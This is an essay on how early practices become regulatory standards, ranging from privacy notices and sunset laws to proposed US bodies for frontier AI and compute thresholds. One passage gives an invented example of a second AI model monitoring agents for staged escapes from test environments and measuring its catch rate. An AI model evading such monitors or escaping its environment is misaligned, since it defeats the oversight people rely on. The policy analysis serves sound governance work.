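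Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that Americans would each need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every site they visited. FTC staff accepted in 2010 that people typically do not read the policies, but by then the advertising business relied on them for consent. A 2009 change to EU law led to the banners that ask visitors to accept cookies, the small files sites use to recognise them. In November 2025, 17 years after McDonald and Cranor's estimate, the European Commission proposed reducing the number of banners.

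It was reasonable to ask the companies for their useful knowledge, but they also helped choose the measure of success. That measure was whether a site had a notice, and nobody had to show that visitors understood it.

### Is a practice ready to become a standard?

An oversight body can reduce these risks by checking three things before it turns a practice into a standard:

1. Somebody has compared the practice with the alternatives, including cheaper ones.
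2. It improves an outcome that people can measure, such as the number of break-ins, and not only the amount of paperwork.
3. It works outside the firm that devised it.

Burr's advice would have failed the first two tests. The privacy notice passed the third easily, which helps to explain why it spread.

Suppose a developer uses a second AI model to watch its agents for attempts to leave a test environment (the numbers are invented). Testers stage 50 escapes, and the second model catches 40. A cheaper program that only watches for unusual network traffic catches 30 out of another 50. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of

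√(0.8 × 0.2/50 + 0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 0.09.

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true advantage could be from 2 to 38 points. With 200 staged escapes for each method and the same catch rates, the interval would narrow to 11 to 29 points. The extra tests are worth paying for if every developer will have to buy the more expensive method.

The body then tries the second model at four other developers, where it catches 81%, 78%, 52% and 49% of escapes. The two developers with poor results keep less detailed logs of what their agents do. If the body had required the method after the first trial, these two could have complied and still missed about half of the escapes. The body now knows that a standard also has to cover the logs.

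A practice that fails one of these checks can still be useful. The body can ask firms to report whether they use it and what happens when they do. The research on sandboxes suggests that fixing the details too early can stop firms from working out what a general duty requires.

### Drafting the standard

Companies should supply evidence about what is feasible, but people with no stake in the result should set the pass mark. The body can publish who proposed each clause, who employs them and which objections it rejected. It also needs a deadline and enough paid drafters, because a committee of volunteers can run years late, as the EU's did.

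The standard should then allow other methods that work equally well. Britain's Health and Safety Executive does this with its approved codes of practice. An employer who follows the code is normally doing enough to comply with the law on the points it covers. An employer who uses another method may also comply, but would have to prove it if prosecuted. For AI agents, the body could accept any method that catches at least 75% of staged escapes, and give the second model as one example. Developers could then adopt a better method without waiting for a new edition of the standard. Every method would face the same test, which avoids the drift seen with hip implants.

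*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an Institute for Law & AI article, recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text so that courts and officials don't treat a convenient measure as the goal. The oversight body should also keep a public list of the laws, contracts and purchasing rules that cite its standard. The SEC's experience suggests that each reference will need separate attention if the standard turns out to be wrong.

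### Do planned reviews happen?

Most advice on regulating new technology includes a plan to review the rules. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends making this the default, because regulators start with little information and the technology keeps changing. It adds that firms may find a way round a rule, which is another reason to review it.

In 2010, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen studied how often this works in practice. They searched American health, safety and environmental regulation for planned adaptation, their term for programmes that both revise their rules in light of new knowledge and take steps to produce that knowledge. They found only a handful of cases.

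One example is the regulation of fine particles in the air. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits every five years, with advice from a standing committee of scientists. When the agency tightened the limits in 1997, the evidence was disputed, so the government also paid for a large research programme, and independent researchers reanalysed the main studies. They largely confirmed the original findings. But the agency missed the five-year deadline for each of its next three reviews, which it completed in 2006, 2012 and 2020, often only after a lawsuit forced it to finish.

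Sunset clauses are a stronger form of planned review, and some apply to whole agencies. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1981. Legislatures had to review many small agencies on a fixed schedule. The reviews took a lot of work and rarely led to the closure of an important agency. By 1990, about a third of the states had repealed or suspended their laws. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* likewise reports that American agencies often treat required reviews as a formality, though reviews often work well in other countries.

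Setting a date is therefore not enough, because the review also needs its own budget, fresh data and a reviewer who did not write the standard. Some events also cannot wait for a scheduled review. In aviation, another of the cases McCray and colleagues found, independent investigators examine accidents and make recommendations, and the government has to answer each one within 90 days. An AI regulator could give outside investigators a similar right to investigate and get a reply after any serious escape, or when a model below its threshold shows dangerous capabilities in a test.

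The body must also decide what happens if nobody carries out the review. If the whole standard lapses, the public may lose protection by accident, but if it continues, firms that like it have no reason to want a review. As a compromise, the body could let only the listed method lapse and keep the general duty and the pass mark. Until the review was finished, firms would have to prove that their methods work, which would give those that benefit most from the old standard a reason to press for a new one.

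### A standards authority run by the industry

The United States is now arguing about who should write its first AI standards, but the government has already been acting without any. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), officials twice improvised regulation of new models this summer because they were worried about cyberattacks. In August the government and the largest companies agreed on a voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they kept it secret and that smaller developers objected. The secrecy makes the framework hard to follow for developers who aren't allowed to read it.

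Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an alternative on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers must join and fund, and which the SEC supervises. Developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first, but SiliconANGLE quotes Hassabis as writing that models would have to pass before release in the US once the method was "shown to be effective and robust". That order is sensible because the standard would be tested before it became compulsory.

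The administration considered a similar regulator (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026) but could not agree on it. Li Jia's Wallstreetcn report on the plan relays an account that opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia stalled the order. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the three companies hoped to launch their own body by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but nobody had explained how it would enforce those standards.

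The best argument for this plan is that the companies have the experts. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier considers existing government systems unsuited to detecting the risks or judging whether a laboratory's safeguards are good enough. Another argument is independence from politicians. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing in place of a regulator the White House controls. However, a body independent of the White House can still depend on the companies it judges.

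FINRA's history shows the danger. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, both ran and policed the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never used the odd eighths for many leading shares, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to enforce its rules and that dealers had too much influence over it. The association had to spend $100 million on better policing, and dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims.

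Outsiders discovered the problem because the prices were public, and the SEC could force a change because it supervised the association. The planned AI authority would have no such supervisor, and most results of AI safety tests are private. The authority would also decide which models need evaluation. Li writes that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round, and that some people fear a new barrier to entry. If the founders' testing methods suit models that run on their own servers, a rival that publishes its weights could struggle to comply even if its model is less dangerous.

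In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare industry funding to bond issuers paying for their own credit ratings. FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by giving public members a majority on its board, but those members can develop conflicts of interest over time. Nguyen and colleagues want the definitions of "safe" and "tested" funded entirely from outside the industry, while AI companies could fund shared testing equipment. This division makes sense, although whoever builds the equipment will influence what is easy to measure.

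The law may also require adding government supervision later. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably cannot expel a broker before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. A private AI authority that tried to keep a model off the market would probably face a similar challenge. Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute article on the lessons of financial crises, accepts a self-regulatory body only as one part of a public system.

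### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September the White House announced a second, looser arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the four-point Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promise to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems. They also promise to have outside assessors examine these controls and an independent board-level committee review progress.

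The commitment could take effect immediately, and it includes Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed a new regulator. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step that leaves questions open. If companies do appoint auditors and board committees, a later law could give those people duties and protection. The promises are public, so an authority could act against a company that misled customers about keeping them.

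But the announcement included no means of enforcement. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies compete closely, so each has a reason to expose a rival's failure but also a reason to keep the shared requirements easy to meet.

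An audit also needs a criterion. If each company chooses its own, an auditor can find that all six follow their procedures even though their models face very different levels of scrutiny. Courts might later treat the committee and the audit as proof of reasonable care, as they did with the personnel offices that companies set up under anti-discrimination law. The committee would matter most when staff disagree with managers. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff had raised months before the Hugging Face break-in. A company could show that its committee works by publishing how many such warnings the committee received and what it did about them.

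### Standards set by government

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that criticised SB 53, wants the government to write the standards. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would let developers contribute evidence, but "input is different from authorship". Each large developer would still write its own safety framework, but a federal regulator would set the minimum that every framework must meet in five areas, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

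Under the plan, private verifiers could eventually help check whether a company follows its framework, but only the government could judge whether the framework is good enough. This separates two questions that are easy to confuse in an audit. Developers would pay the verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, no verifier could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer, and the government would assign some of the audits. Similar terms made auditors in Gujarat more honest.

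The best argument for ARI's plan is that the acceptable level of risk is a political choice, so people whom voters can remove should make it. But government can be captured too. It would have to hire many of its experts from the companies it regulates, and a president could favour one company or punish another. ARI would restrict movement between examiners and developers and tie decisions to criteria in the law. An emergency order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. These limits would protect better against political misuse than the present system, in which, by ARI's account, the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria".

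ARI's rule that the minimum may never fall creates a greater risk of entrenchment. ARI would allow the regulator to relax a technical requirement if safety stays at least as high. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science for measuring frontier models, so the regulator might be unable to prove that safety had not fallen. NIST's decision to drop regular password changes would have looked like a lower standard to anyone who counted requirements. The recombinant DNA rules could be relaxed within a few years because no law required every earlier precaution to stay. ARI's plan would be easier to correct if the regulator could remove a requirement that had failed a fair test, even without proof that its replacement was better.

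The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, with staggered reviews in the later years. Nine years is a long time in AI. Researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, only in 2017. The regulator would update the standards more often than that, but ARI doesn't specify how often.

Despite the dispute, the plans could be combined. An industry body could develop tests and share incident data while a public regulator sets the pass mark and decides when to change it. Congress would still have to act, and Duball describes it as at an impasse. If the industry body opens before the regulator does, it should at least publish its test results, include developers of open models when it drafts standards, and set a date on which those standards lapse unless someone outside the industry has reviewed them.

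### Computing power and other choices that are spreading

Some early choices are becoming standards without anyone testing them. In October 2023 a presidential order set a reporting threshold for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California put the same number into SB 53 that September. ARI's plan also uses it, together with a minimum of $100 million in yearly spending on training. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

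The compute threshold is easy to check and exempts small developers, but it quickly becomes outdated as a measure of danger. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace has continued, the requirement has fallen by a factor of about 27 in the 38 months since the presidential order. A model as capable as one at the threshold in 2023 would now need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the EU's limit. The estimate is uncertain, but a much slower pace would only postpone the problem.

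The United States made this mistake with its export controls on supercomputers. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes how the controls used the number of operations per second to decide which machines needed a licence. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the limit six times, from 195 million in 1991 to 85,000 million in 2000, a 436-fold increase.

The government kept revising the number after the measure itself had failed. By the late 1990s, anyone could link many cheap computers into a cluster more powerful than most supercomputers, so limiting single machines no longer achieved much. The measure stayed in place until 2006, nearly seven years after it had stopped working. Reviewers of an AI threshold should therefore check which dangerous models fell below it and which harmless ones exceeded it before anyone discusses a new number.

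A threshold can be updated faster when an agency sets it by rule, because changing a number in a statute usually takes a new law. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China by agency rule. Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay just within the limits, and the department changed the rule a year later. ARI would let its regulator adjust the threshold and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do.

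Other early choices are spreading in the same way:

| Early choice | Where it has spread | Evidence still missing | Reasonable use for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold based on training computation | US state laws, the EU and ARI's plan | How many dangerous models it misses | Deciding who must report, but not which models are safe |
| Safety framework that each developer writes, first published by Anthropic in 2023 | At least 12 companies, three US states and the EU's code | Whether frameworks reduce harm | A source of information, with common minimum contents |
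| Clearing AI medical devices by likeness to older ones | Most AI devices the FDA has authorised | Whether patients do better | Low-risk devices, compared with a fixed reference |
| Outside audits and a board committee | The Joint Commitment; audits also in Illinois | What an auditor should test | Trials in which different auditors examine the same model |

An early definition is easiest to correct before others adopt it. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, with a definition so broad that it also covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The state had to repeal the law and write another, but no other state had copied the original yet.

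California will soon have an opportunity of this kind. Under SB 53, the state's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions, including the computing threshold. But only the legislature can change them, and New York's version of the law takes effect on the same day.
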